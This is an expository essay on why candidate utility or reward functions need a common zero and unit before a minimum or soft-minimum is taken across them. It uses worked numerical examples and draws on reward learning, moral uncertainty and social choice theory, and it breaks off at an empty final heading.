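# Normalizing candidate utility functions before taking a minimum or soft-minimum

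## What is being combined, and why has it no fixed zero or unit?

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. In decision theory, the study of rational choice, an agent usually has one utility function and picks the *option* (an action or policy open to it) with the highest expected value. Sometimes, though, an agent has several *candidates*, meaning utility functions that might be right, and does not know which one is. A cautious agent can score each option by the lowest value any candidate gives it, then choose the option with the highest score.

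Taking a minimum or soft-minimum compares utilities across candidate functions, but each function's zero and unit are conventions, like those of Celsius and Fahrenheit. The comparison is meaningful only after both are set for every candidate. *Normalization* is a procedure for setting them, and different procedures can lead the same agent to different choices.

### Where the candidates come from

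Many candidate utility functions are reward functions from machine learning, which score an AI system's behaviour so that training can adjust the system towards higher scores. Good reward functions are hard to write by hand, so engineers often infer them from data, such as an expert's demonstrations or people's choices between pairs of outputs. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) noted in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with infinite data.

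Suppose designers train an agent on video game levels in which a coin is always at the right-hand end. "Get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" then earn identical rewards on every training level. More levels like these would not distinguish the two goals, but a level with the coin in the middle would. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) describe the same problem for rewards inferred from demonstrations in general. Even if we knew the expert's behaviour exactly, many rewards would explain it, and these can lead to different behaviour in a new environment.

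Moral theories can also supply candidates. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) imagine Alice, who has £20 and can spend it on a pleasant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant facts about what the money would do, but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. She has some credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) in each of several moral theories, and each theory assigns her options a level of choiceworthiness, the book's term for the strength of the reasons for choosing them. If a theory's ratings are rich enough to express as numbers, they form a candidate utility function. Alice has nobody who can resolve her uncertainty for her, whereas the designers of the video game could resolve their agent's by answering one question.

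### Why the numbers can shift and stretch

Where do utility numbers come from in the first place? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) works through a traveller who likes Cardiff better than Bangkok and Bangkok better than Amsterdam. The ranking alone doesn't show how close Bangkok comes to Cardiff. To find out, offer the traveller a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam as an alternative to a certain trip to Bangkok, and vary the odds until the traveller is indifferent. Say this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. Set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and Bangkok must get the lottery's expected utility:

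(1/4 × 0) + (3/4 × 1) = 3/4.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, the same lottery puts Bangkok at 4, since (1/4 × 1) + (3/4 × 5) = 4. The new numbers are the old ones multiplied by 4, plus 1, and they describe the traveller's preferences equally well.

The general rule follows in a line of algebra. Take any utility function u and replace it with a·u + b, where a is positive. If a lottery gives outcome k with probability p_k, its expected utility becomes

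Σ p_k (a·u_k + b) = a Σ p_k u_k + b,

because the probabilities sum to 1. Every lottery's score passes through the same change, so no two lotteries swap places. The constant b is the *offset*, which moves the zero, and a is the *scale*, which changes the unit.

Rescaling that preserves only the order of the cities can change the traveller's preferences over lotteries. Squaring the first set of numbers keeps the cities in order, but it lowers Bangkok to 9/16 while the lottery stays at 3/4, so the squared numbers describe somebody who would rather take the lottery than go to Bangkok. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the general result in the 1940s. As the textbook chapter *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* states it, if an agent's preferences over lotteries meet a short list of conditions, such as transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), then a utility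 function represents them, and any two functions that do so differ at most in zero and unit.

The same chapter compares utility with the mercury thermometer. Mercury expands as it warms, and the maker must mark two points on the glass to turn the column's height into a number, say 0 for freezing water and 100 for boiling water. Other marks would also work. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 Fahrenheit and 20 Celsius is 68, so "twice as hot" is true on one scale and false on the other. Comparisons between *differences* hold on both scales. The step from 10 to 20 Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, and in Fahrenheit both steps are 18 degrees.

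The comparison with temperature is limited because temperature has an absolute zero, as the online post *Terminology suggestion* concedes while recommending the phrase "degrees utility". Utility would have a real zero only with an extra assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* give the example of an argument that rational preferences must include a privileged option worth exactly zero. Ratios of distances from that option would then be meaningful.

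The thermometer analogy also fails in a way that matters more for an agent with several candidates. Anyone can calibrate two thermometers with different markings by putting them in the same bath, because both respond to one temperature. But two candidate utility functions differ on what is valuable, so there may be no common quantity for both to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about people. Two travellers might agree on every ranking and every lottery, while for one of them the holidays range from living hell to a dream come true and for the other from bad to quite bad. No one could detect this difference from their preferences alone.

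This freedom also causes trouble in practice. One cautious way to act on demonstrations is to choose the policy with the smallest worst-case *regret*, where regret is how far an option falls short, under one candidate reward function, of the best achievable under that candidate. But if a reward function makes the expert's behaviour optimal, so does the same function multiplied by a thousand, and every shortfall is then a thousand times as large. Lazzati and Metelli point out that the worst-case regret over the whole set of fitting rewards is infinite for every permitted policy. The existing method avoids this by admitting only reward functions whose values lie between −1 and +1. This restriction makes the calculation possible but does not justify the choice of unit, and they object that nobody knows what bias it introduces compared with some other bounded set.

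### Three rules for combining candidates

The value of option x under candidate i is u_i(x). Each candidate has a weight w_i, typically the agent's credence in it, and the weights sum to 1.

The *weighted sum* scores an option by its average value across the candidates, Σ w_i u_i(x). The *minimum rule* scores it by min_i u_i(x), its lowest value, and the candidate that supplies this lowest value is the *binding candidate* for that option. Weights play no part in the minimum rule: a candidate with one chance in a thousand of being right can bind just as firmly as the favourite. The *soft-minimum* is a smooth rule that runs between the other two:

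S(x) = −(1/β) log Σ w_i exp(−β u_i(x)).

Here β is a positive number, the *sharpness*. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) proves, for equal weights, that such a formula tends to the plain average as the sharpness approaches 0 and to the minimum as it grows without limit. The second limit also holds for unequal weights. If m is an option's lowest value and w is the weight of its binding candidate, the sum inside the logarithm lies between w·exp(−βm) and exp(−βm), so S(x) lies between m and m + log(1/w)/β. The gap between S(x) and m shrinks as β rises, but slowly if the binding candidate has a tiny weight, which is how the soft-minimum, unlike the minimum, takes account of credence.

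For small β, the soft-minimum is close to the weighted average minus β/2 times the variance of the option's values across the candidates. In effect it charges an option for disagreement. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), on AI systems trained from human feedback, derives the average and the worst case as two limits of one pessimistic reward, and interprets the choice between them as a choice of how much power to give an imaginary adversary over the agent's beliefs. (The β in that paper runs the other way, with large values giving the average.)

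For example, the rules give different results when two candidates have equal weight, the lopsided option is worth 1.0 under one and 0.1 under the other, and the even option is worth 0.5 under both.

| Rule | Lopsided option | Even option | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.55 | 0.50 | lopsided |
| Soft-minimum, β = 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.50 | lopsided |
| Soft-minimum, β = 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | even |
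| Soft-minimum, β = 10 | 0.17 | 0.50 | even |
| Minimum rule | 0.10 | 0.50 | even |

Why would a designer want the bottom of this table? Because under a minimum, an option has to be acceptable to every candidate, and high marks from a mistaken candidate cannot buy off a disaster under the correct one. In the video game, the cautious agent picks up the coin on its way to the right-hand end. (The online post *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* contends that any good reason for using a minimum could go into a weighted average instead.)

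"Acceptable to every candidate" has a clear meaning when each candidate records only whether a response is acceptable. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) studies a minimum over all the reward functions still consistent with the data, with examples in which a response earns either 1 or 0. A response then scores 1 only if every remaining reward function gives it 1. The paper also shows that the rule fails when no response satisfies all of them, because every response can score 0 and the rule then cannot distinguish between them. In these examples the zero and the unit are already fixed, since a 1 means the same thing under each reward function. Graded utilities have no such shared zero or unit. Whether 0.1 in the table is a catastrophe or a mild disappointment depends on an offset and a scale that the second candidate's preferences do not determine, and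 changing that candidate's offset alone could make the minimum rule select the lopsided option.

The rules differ in which *intertheoretic comparisons*, or comparisons of value across moral theories, they require. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord distinguish two kinds. Theories are unit-comparable if it makes sense to say that the gap between two options on one theory is, for example, three times the gap between two options on another. They are level-comparable if it makes sense to say that an option stands higher on one theory than some option does on another. MacAskill and colleagues set level-comparability aside, and their default rule, a weighted sum, does not require it. An offset added to one theory raises the weighted sum of every option by the same amount, so the ranking of options does not change. The minimum rule requires level-comparability because it compares levels directly.

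With two candidate utility functions and fixed weights, the choice made by a weighted sum depends on one undetermined number, the ratio of the two scales. The minimum rule also depends on the distance between the zeros. The soft-minimum depends on both of these and on a third number, the overall scale relative to β, because doubling every value of every candidate has the same effect on the choice as doubling β.

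### Normalizing alone or together

A normalization picks a scale a_i and an offset b_i for each candidate and replaces u_i with a_i·u_i + b_i. The online essay *Intertheoretic utility comparison* shows what can happen without one. An agent is nearly sure of average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average welfare, and has a little credence in total utilitarianism, which ranks them by the sum. In an otherwise empty universe, it can create one very happy person or a thousand less happy ones. If the welfare levels are 10 and 1 and the credences are 99% and 1%, the single person scores 10 on both theories. The thousand people score 1 on the average view and 1,000 on the total view, for a weighted sum of 10.99. The thousand people therefore win because the total view's numbers are bigger, even though the agent almost entirely rejects that view.

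The essay divides the remedies into two kinds. An *individual* normalization sets each candidate's scale and offset without using the other candidates or any of the credences. For example, it might set every candidate's worst option to 0 and its best to 1. An individual normalization can still depend on context, as this one depends on which options exist. *RVPO* (2026), a training method for AI systems with several objectives, also normalizes individually. It subtracts each reward's mean over a group of sampled outputs and divides by the standard deviation before taking a soft-minimum. Its rewards are goals to pursue jointly, whereas candidates are rival guesses at a single goal, but both need a common scale.

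In a *collective* normalization, a candidate's scale may depend on the other candidates and on the credences. The essay's examples come from bargaining theory, which treats the candidates as parties to a negotiation. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of the parties' gains over a fallback outcome. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of its greatest possible gain. Reproducing either result with a weighted sum requires choosing each party's scale in light of the other parties. However, whether a method counts as collective depends on the rule applied after normalization. A minimum rule applied to the fractions of possible gain reaches much the same outcome as Kalai–Smorodinsky without adjusting any party's scale to the others.

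An individual normalization lets us add a new candidate without changing the old candidates' numbers. A collective normalization can depend on how sharply the candidates conflict. With either approach, we have to choose a zero and a unit for every candidate and justify those choices.

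## How does shifting or stretching one candidate change the choice?

Suppose an agent has three options, A, B and C, and two candidates, u1 and u2, each with credence 1/2. The agent must pick one option and can't randomize.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| u2 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

A is best under u1 and worst under u2, C is the reverse, and B comes second under both. Under the minimum rule, A scores 1, B scores 4 and C scores 2, so the agent chooses the compromise, B.

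The rows below keep u1 fixed and rewrite u2 in four ways, none of which changes the preferences it represents. Under u2, B lies three-fifths of the way from A to C, because (4 − 1)/(6 − 1) = 3/5, and this fraction is the same in every row. The brackets give the binding candidate for each score.

| Change to u2 | New values of u2 | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Minimum rule | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
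| none | 1, 4, 6 | 1 (u2) | 4 (u2) | 2 (u1) | B | A |
| add 10 | 11, 14, 16 | 10 (u1) | 6 (u1) | 2 (u1) | A | A |
| subtract 10 | −9, −6, −4 | −9 (u2) | −6 (u2) | −4 (u2) | C | A |
| multiply by 10 | 10, 40, 60 | 10 (both) | 6 (u1) | 2 (u1) | A | C |
| multiply by 0.1 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.1 (u2) | 0.4 (u2) | 0.6 (u2) | C | A |

Each of the three options wins under the minimum rule in some row, although nobody's preferences have changed. (Normalizing by range or by variance would turn all five versions of u2 into the same function, which is much of the appeal of those repairs.)

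### Moving a zero

Adding 10 to u2 raises each of its values above the matching value of u1. The minimum then equals u1 for all three options, and the agent acts as if it were certain of u1. Subtracting 10 puts u2 below u1 everywhere, so u2 alone determines the choice. Smaller offsets may not change the choice, since B stays the choice for any offset between −2 and 5. At 5, A's score reaches 6, which is B's maximum score because u1 caps it there, and beyond that A is ahead. At −2, B's score falls to 2, equal to C's.

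The minimum rule is meant to be cautious, but it lets the candidate with the lowest utilities determine the choice, and how low those utilities are depends partly on an arbitrary choice of zero point and scale. Giving that candidate a low credence doesn't reduce its influence, because the minimum rule ignores credences.

Shifting one candidate doesn't change which option has the highest sum. Adding 10 to u2 raises the totals for A, B and C from 11, 10 and 8 to 21, 20 and 18, so A still wins by 1.

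Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) encountered this problem in *Inverse Reward Design* while building a cautious robot. In their example, a designer writes a reward function for crossing grass and dirt but forgets about lava. The robot treats this function only as evidence of what she wanted. It samples from the reward functions she might have meant and plans for the worst case in the sample. Each reward function is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers describing the terrain. Subtracting a constant from the features therefore shifts each reward function by an amount that depends on its weights.

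Suppose the robot has two actions, and we re-encode the features by subtracting the second action's features from those of both. The second action then has a reward of 0 under every reward function. The first has a positive reward under the functions that rank it higher and a negative reward under the others. Unless every sampled function ranks the first action higher, its minimum reward is below 0 and the robot takes the second. If we subtract the first action's features instead, the robot takes the first action unless every sampled function ranks the second higher. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that a robot that maximized expected reward would choose the same action under any of these encodings.

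Free offsets also arise in reward models, which score a language model's answers. A common method trains a reward model on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt, and the fit depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt therefore doesn't change the fit, and the constant can vary from prompt to prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) concludes that if several reward models have different constants, the minimum and median of their scores are meaningless.

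### Stretching a candidate

Multiplying u2 by 10 has the same effect on the minimum rule as adding 10. It makes u2 at least as large as u1 for every option, so the minimum equals u1 and A wins. Multiplying by 0.1 puts all of u2's values below 1, so the minimum equals u2 for every option and C wins. B still wins for any factor between 0.5 and 6.

The sum moves in the opposite direction. If the factor is a, the three totals are

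A: 10 + a,  B: 6 + 4a,  C: 2 + 6a.

A wins while a is below 4/3, B wins between 4/3 and 2, and C wins above 2. The sum's choice depends only on the gaps between each candidate's values, and stretching u2 widens its gaps until they outweigh those in u1. Enlarging u2 therefore moves the sum towards C, the best option under u2, while the same enlargement stops u2 from affecting the choice under the minimum rule. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, describes the same contrast in the division of goods among people. Maximizing the sum of utilities favours whoever has the most magnified utilities, while maximizing the minimum follows whoever has the most scaled-down ones. Multiplying a candidate by 10 would thus give it more influence under a sum but, if the values are positive, less under a minimum.

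The restriction to positive values matters because a stretch moves each value away from zero, raising positive values and lowering negative ones. Subtracting the same number from all six values in the example never changes the minimum rule's choice by itself, because every score falls by the same amount. But it does change the effect of stretching or shrinking u2.

| Subtracted from every value | u1 | u2 | Choice with u2 × 0.1 | Choice with u2 unchanged | Choice with u2 × 10 |
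|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 6, 2 | 1, 4, 6 | C | B | A |
| 5 | 5, 1, −3 | −4, −1, 1 | B | B | C |
| 11 | −1, −5, −9 | −10, −7, −5 | A | B | C |

In the bottom row every value is negative, and the results of the top row are reversed. Scaling up u2 now lowers its values to −100, −70 and −50, which makes it the minimum for every option. Costs, penalties and regret behave this way when we write them as negative utilities. Scaling up a candidate made up of penalties gives it more influence under a minimum, just as it does under a sum.

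In the middle row, u2 is negative for A and B and positive for C. Multiplying u2 by ten gives A and B very low scores, while C's score depends only on u1. No positive factor makes A win in this row, because A's u2 is always further below zero than B's. In each of the three rows, a sum picks A, A and C in turn, whatever we subtract.

### Under the soft-minimum, an offset acts as a credence

The soft-minimum, S(x) = −(1/β) log Σ w_i exp(−β u_i(x)), has the weights w_i inside it, and an offset turns out to be a change in those weights. Add b_i to candidate i, and its term becomes

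w_i exp(−β(u_i(x) + b_i)) = [w_i exp(−β b_i)] exp(−β u_i(x)).

The factor in square brackets doesn't depend on the option, so adding b_i to a candidate is the same as multiplying its weight by exp(−β b_i). The new weights no longer sum to 1, but dividing them all by their total changes every option's score by the same constant, which doesn't change the ranking.

At β = 1, adding 10 to u2 multiplies its weight by exp(−10), or about 1/22,000. An agent that began with even credences now acts as if it were almost certain of u1, and it chooses A. At β = 0.1, the same offset multiplies the weight by 0.37, which lowers the credence in u2 from 50% to about 27%. At β = 10, an offset of 1 reduces the weight by the same factor of 22,000.

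A shift can also cancel a difference in credences. Suppose an agent carefully examines the evidence and arrives at credences of 99% and 1% for two candidates. At β = 1, subtracting log 99 (about 4.6) from the unlikely candidate's utility function makes the agent choose exactly as it would with even credences and no shift. An observer couldn't distinguish the two cases from the agent's choices. A designer therefore has to fix each utility function's zero point before the credences can mean anything.

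### A stretch gives each candidate its own sharpness

Multiplying candidate i by a_i changes its term to w_i exp(−β a_i u_i(x)), which is the original candidate's term with sharpness β a_i instead of β. If u2 is stretched and u1 is not, the formula therefore uses a different sharpness for each.

Minus the logarithm falls as its argument rises, so the option with the highest S(x) is the one with the smallest sum of terms. Each term is a penalty that shrinks as the option does better under that candidate. When sharpness is high, the penalty is very large for values below zero and negligible for values well above it, so zero again acts as a pass mark. When sharpness is low, the penalty falls in almost a straight line as the value rises, as it would for an average.

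A stretch can therefore push the soft-minimum in either direction. With u2 multiplied by ten, the soft-minimum picks C for β below about 0.035, as the sum does, then B for β up to about 0.17, and A above that, as the minimum rule does. The training method *RVPO* standardizes its rewards before taking a soft-minimum because raw rewards differ in scale and in how often they are nonzero.

### Disagreement depends on where the zeros are

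The soft-minimum's charge for disagreement at small β comes out of two expansions. Write m for the weighted mean of an option's values across the candidates and v for their variance. When β is small, exp(−βu) is close to 1 − βu + β²u²/2, and its weighted average is

1 − βm + β²(m² + v)/2.

The logarithm of 1 + z is close to z − z²/2, which turns this into −βm + β²v/2. Dividing by −β gives

S ≈ m − (β/2)v.

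With the original numbers, A has mean 5.5 and variance 20.25, B has mean 5 and variance 1, and C has mean 4 and variance 4. The approximate scores of A and B are 5.5 − 10.1β and 5 − 0.5β, which are equal at β = 0.052. The exact formula gives almost the same value. The agent picks A when β is below this value, as it does with the sum, and picks B when β is above it.

With two equally weighted candidates, an option's soft-minimum and minimum scores differ by at most (log 2)/β, where β is the sharpness. B leads C by 2 under the minimum rule, so the two rules must agree once β exceeds 0.35. In the example they agree at a much lower β, but the guaranteed threshold depends on the size of B's lead, and therefore on the unit.

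An offset changes the variance between candidates. With two equally weighted candidates, the variance is a quarter of the squared difference between their values. Adding an offset b to u2 makes that difference 9 − b for A and 2 − b for B. At b = 0 the candidates seem to disagree sharply about A and hardly at all about B. At b = 5.5 they disagree equally about both, and at b = 9 they agree perfectly about A while B looks controversial. The soft-minimum formula penalizes disagreement, measured as a difference between levels, and the candidates' preferences alone don't determine how large that difference is.

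### The worst case over credences

The soft-minimum has a second form that makes the role of the offset easier to see. For each option,

S(x) = min over q of { Σ q_i u_i(x) + (1/β) Σ q_i log(q_i / w_i) },

where q ranges over all sets of weights that sum to 1. The first part is an average taken with the weights q instead of the agent's own weights w. The second is 1/β times the relative entropy of q from w, a measure of how far q has moved: it is 0 when q equals w and positive otherwise. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026), which concerns agents unsure how their environment behaves, derives this form from a classical identity, the Donsker–Varadhan formula.

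To see why this holds, let q* be the weights proportional to w_i exp(−β u_i(x)). Written in terms of q*, the expression in braces equals S(x) plus 1/β times the relative entropy of q from q*. The relative entropy is never negative and is zero only at q = q*, so the expression's minimum is S(x).

We can picture the soft-minimum as an adversary who chooses new credences for each option to lower its score, but incurs a penalty for departing from the agent's own. At β = 0.1, the adversary facing option A raises the credence in u2 from 50% to 71%. The average falls from 5.5 to 3.60, the penalty adds 0.92, and A scores 4.52. The adversary can do little to lower B's score, because the candidates' values for B are only 2 apart, and B scores 4.95. As β approaches 0, the penalty becomes so large that the adversary keeps the agent's credences, and the score returns to the plain average. As β grows,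 the penalty disappears, and the adversary puts all the credence on the candidate that gives the option its lowest value.

An offset b_i adds q_i b_i to the expression in braces, so the adversary, who minimizes that expression, has less reason to place credence on a candidate with a higher offset. In the average limit, the adversary must keep the weights w_i, so the offsets add the same Σ w_i b_i to every option and don't affect the choice. In the minimum limit, there is no penalty for departing from the weights, and an offset alone can keep the adversary away from a candidate. Between these limits, the offsets can be absorbed into the penalty, which then measures departures from the weights w_i exp(−β b_i), scaled to sum to 1, as in the reweighting described earlier.

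The adversary's weights q* also measure how strongly the score responds to each candidate. If u_i(x) rises slightly, S(x) rises by q*_i times as much. In *RVPO*, the corresponding weights determine how much each reward contributes to training, and rewards on which an output does badly get more weight. Adding a constant to one reward would change these weights without changing its ranking of outputs.

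Economists use the same penalty for uncertainty about the probabilities of events. *A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty* (2021) traces it to the "multiplier preferences" of Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, which describe someone who has a reference set of probabilities but doesn't fully trust it. That person has one utility function for every scenario. A £100 loss in a recession and a £100 loss in a boom are evaluated with the same function, so their utilities already share a zero and a unit. An agent unsure of its utility function can use the formula too, but it has to get a common zero and unit some other way.

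### Comparable units and comparable levels

The same problems arise in social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking. There, each person's utility function plays the role of a candidate. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 framework allowed no comparison between one person's utility and another's. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, credits Amartya Sen with opening up the subject by letting a rule use the utility numbers themselves, then asking which changes to those numbers must leave its ranking the same. A comparison between people is meaningful only if it stays the same under all of those changes.

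The distinction between comparing units and comparing levels applies to people as well as to moral theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out which changes to people's utilities preserve each comparison. Adding a different constant to each person's utility preserves unit comparisons, as long as everyone's scale changes by the same factor. Any increasing transformation preserves level comparisons, as long as it is the same for everyone.

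D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, proved that these two kinds of information lead to two different rules. Both results assume that the ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two, that an option ranks higher if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody, and that people's names don't matter. If a rule that meets these conditions can use unit comparisons but not level comparisons, it must be the sum. If it can use level comparisons but not unit comparisons, and it meets two further conditions, it must be *leximin*, which is the minimum rule with ties broken by the next-lowest value. The first further condition requires that people who are indifferent between all the options not affect the ranking. The second excludes the mirror-image rule, which gives priority to the best-off person. The sum also satisfies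 both of these, so the two rules differ only because of the information they use.

In the running example, replacing all six numbers with their square roots keeps their order, so the minimum rule still chooses B. The highest sum moves from A to B, with totals of 4.16, 4.45 and 3.86, because square roots shrink the large gaps more than the small ones.

For candidates that also rank lotteries, a minimum requires at least as much comparability as a sum. Taking square roots of u2 would distort its preferences over lotteries, so we are free to choose only its offset and scale. Suppose we knew, at two different utility levels, that a particular lottery under u1 was level with a particular lottery under u2. Each fact gives an equation, and the two equations fix both the offset and the scale. Comparable levels therefore imply comparable units, whereas comparable units leave the zeros free. D'Aspremont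 and Gevers suspected something similar about people, namely that once any comparisons between them were allowed, using levels alone did not really require weaker assumptions.

Sharing a zero doesn't help if the units stay free. Suppose that neither stretching u2 alone nor adding the same constant to both candidates may change the choice. If we double u2, add 1 to both candidates, and then halve u2, we get u1 + 1 and u2 + 0.5. None of these steps may change the choice, yet u2 has moved by half a unit relative to u1. Other factors and constants produce any relative offset we like. A zero helps only if it is a real one that we may not shift. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) shows that a rule can then multiply the values instead of adding them. In the example, the products are 10, 24 and 12, and B wins whatever positive factor we apply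 to u2.

Under the soft-minimum, unlike the other two rules, the choice also depends on the overall scale of the utilities relative to β. At β = 0.04, the agent in the example picks A. If both utilities are recorded in units a tenth of the size, every number is ten times larger, and the agent picks B at the same β.

| Rule | Changes that never alter its choice | What has to be comparable |
|---|---|---|
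| Weighted sum | a separate offset for each candidate; one common scale | units |
| Minimum | the same increasing transformation of every candidate | levels |
| Soft-minimum with β fixed | one common offset | levels and units, with a unit tied to β |

An example from Roberts shows what this extra information does. Suppose a rule uses only comparisons of levels and units, and it ranks the pair of utilities (8, 14) equal to (10, 10). Halving or doubling the scale and then shifting both utilities back shows that the rule must also rank (9, 12) and (6, 18) equal to (10, 10). Such a rule can't become more averse to inequality as inequality grows, but a soft-minimum can. With equal weights and β = 0.24, a soft-minimum scores (8, 14) at 10, the same as (10, 10), but it scores (9, 12) at about 10.2 and (6, 18) at about 8.7. Anyone who wants caution to increase with the size of the possible loss may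 see this as the reason to use a soft-minimum, though it requires a unit with a fixed meaning. D'Aspremont and Gevers also show that if adding a common constant is the only change that must leave the ranking alone, a short list of further conditions, including some aversion to inequality, leaves just two families of rules. These are weighted sums, with weights that depend on who is worse off, and rules with the exponential form of the soft-minimum.

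Comparable units are easier to find than comparable offsets. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) look for a change in the world that raises everyone's utility by the same amount wherever they start, such as an extra unit of a good that each person values at exactly 1. Where such a change exists, it fixes every utility function except for an added constant. They prove that a planner who relies on it, and otherwise accepts Arrow's conditions, must maximize the sum of utilities. If u1 and u2 shared such a unit, maximizing the sum would select A, but the minimum rule could still select A, B or C, depending on the offset between u1 and u2.

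## Is there a correct common scale to discover, or must one be chosen?

The agent described earlier has 99% credence in average utilitarianism and 1% in total utilitarianism, and can create either one person with welfare 10 or a thousand people with welfare 1 each. A credence-weighted sum of the raw numbers favours the thousand. Whether this is a mistake depends on how a unit of value on one theory compares with a unit on the other, and philosophers disagree about whether there is a correct comparison.

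Suppose we multiply the total view's values by a, and write p for the agent's credence in it. Creating the thousand people instead of the single person loses 9 units on the average view and gains 990a on the total view. The weighted sum therefore favours the thousand people when

990a · p > 9(1 − p).

With a = 1, this holds for any credence in the total view above about 0.9%.

Setting a at 1 seems natural if the universe has one inhabitant, because raising that person's welfare by 1 raises both the average and the total by 1. In a universe of a thousand people, the same benefit to one person still adds 1 to the total but only 0.001 to the average. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with an enjoyable cup of tea, which matters less on the average view as the population grows. If we match the units in the larger universe, a falls to 0.001 and the break-even credence rises to about 90%.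 Neither theory specifies which population size to use.

Fixing the value of *a* doesn't stop one theory from dominating the other. MacAskill and colleagues quote an example from the philosopher Brian Hedden, in which a policy raises the population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halves average happiness. With *a* = 1, the policy loses half the original average on the average view and gains 6 billion times that average on the total view, so a credence of one in 12 billion in the total view is enough to justify it. Hedden concludes that on any scale the average view will dominate for small increases in population and the total view for large ones. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* gives a more extreme example, exponential utilitarianism, which multiplies average welfare by two to the power of the population. For ten thousand people with welfare 0.1 each, the result has more than 3,000 digits,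 and practically any credence above zero would be enough for this theory to determine the choice.

At both scales, the agent makes the opposite choice under the minimum rule from the one it makes under the weighted sum. With a = 1, the single person scores 10 and the thousand people score 1, so the agent creates the single person. With a = 0.001, the single person's score falls to 0.01 while the thousand people still score 1, so the agent creates the thousand.

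### Reasons to doubt that theories share a unit

Sceptics hold that there is no correct common scale to discover. In a passage quoted in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, the philosopher John Broome writes that each theory values a change in population in its own units, so most theories of value can't be compared. He concludes that expected value theory can rarely help someone who is uncertain about value.

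The general argument starts from the fact that a utility function's unit can be chosen freely. If a moral theory consists only of a ranking of options and lotteries, nothing in it could make its utility differences larger or smaller than another theory's. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* describes an extreme case in which one theory values only happiness and another values only the cultivation of virtue. Neither theory provides an exchange rate between happiness and virtue, because each gives one of them no value.

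MacAskill and colleagues reply that this argument would also rule out comparisons that seem obvious. Suppose one form of utilitarianism counts only humans and another also counts animals, but they agree on every choice that affects only humans. Saving a human life surely matters equally on both. We also understand the remark that Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was mildly wrong and now thinks it's outrageous, and this remark compares her moral views at two times.

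A sceptic can answer that such remarks mean only that theft has moved down Laura's ranking of acts. MacAskill and colleagues find this unconvincing because rankings can't explain a common kind of moral caution, which involves comparing how much a choice matters under different moral views. Someone who thinks animals probably lack rights may still sensibly avoid factory-farmed chicken, because eating it would be a serious wrong if they do have rights and giving it up would be a small loss if they don't.

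MacAskill and colleagues also reject Hedden's example as a reason for scepticism. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists had ruled this out, this possibility would have dominated any calculation of the test's expected value, but that was no reason to think the destruction of the planet would be less bad. They argue that if a moral theory implies very high stakes, we should represent them as high. They treat the worry about tiny credences in enormous stakes as a problem for decision theory in general.

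### A scale that exists whether or not we know it

MacAskill and colleagues think two theories can agree about every option and every lottery and still differ. They imagine Sophie, who gives her family and friends more moral weight than strangers and then comes to believe that everyone counts equally. She might decide that her relationships never added any value, which lowers her family to the level of strangers. Or she might decide that she stands in a morally important relationship to everyone, which raises strangers to the level of her family. Both changes lead to the same ranking, but everything matters more after the second. MacAskill and colleagues call the second theory an *amplified* version of the first. It would be fitting for Sophie to feel disappointed by the first change and newly connected to strangers by the second.

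MacAskill and colleagues explain the difference with an idea from the philosophy of physical quantities. Absolutists about mass hold that each object has its mass as an intrinsic property, and that relations such as "heavier than" follow from these properties. A world in which everything had twice the mass would then differ from ours, even though every comparison within it would be the same. MacAskill and colleagues propose that options also have intrinsic degrees of choiceworthiness. Theories can then differ in how much choiceworthiness they attribute to an option, as two physical theories can differ about the mass of a particle. The proposal requires moral properties, which they regard as a small addition for anyone who already believes in moral facts. They accept that theories built on a rival view of value may remain incomparable with the rest.

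On this account, "total utilitarianism" is a family of theories, one for each value of a, and the agent has to divide its credence among them. A weighted sum can handle this because only the credence-weighted average of a affects the choice. If the agent splits its 1% evenly between a = 1 and a = 0.001, the average is about 0.5. The agent would create the thousand people only if the average were above 0.9, so it creates the single person.

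The minimum rule can't average in this way, because it treats every version with any credence as a separate candidate. If the agent gives some credence to arbitrarily small values of a, the lowest value of each option in the example can be as close to 0 as we like, and the rule can't rank the options. For options with negative values, arbitrarily large values of a lower the scores without limit. Someone has to exclude the extreme versions, and the agent's choice depends on the cut-off. The agent creates the single person if the smallest permitted a is above 0.1, and the thousand if it's below.

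### Scales that agents construct or calculate

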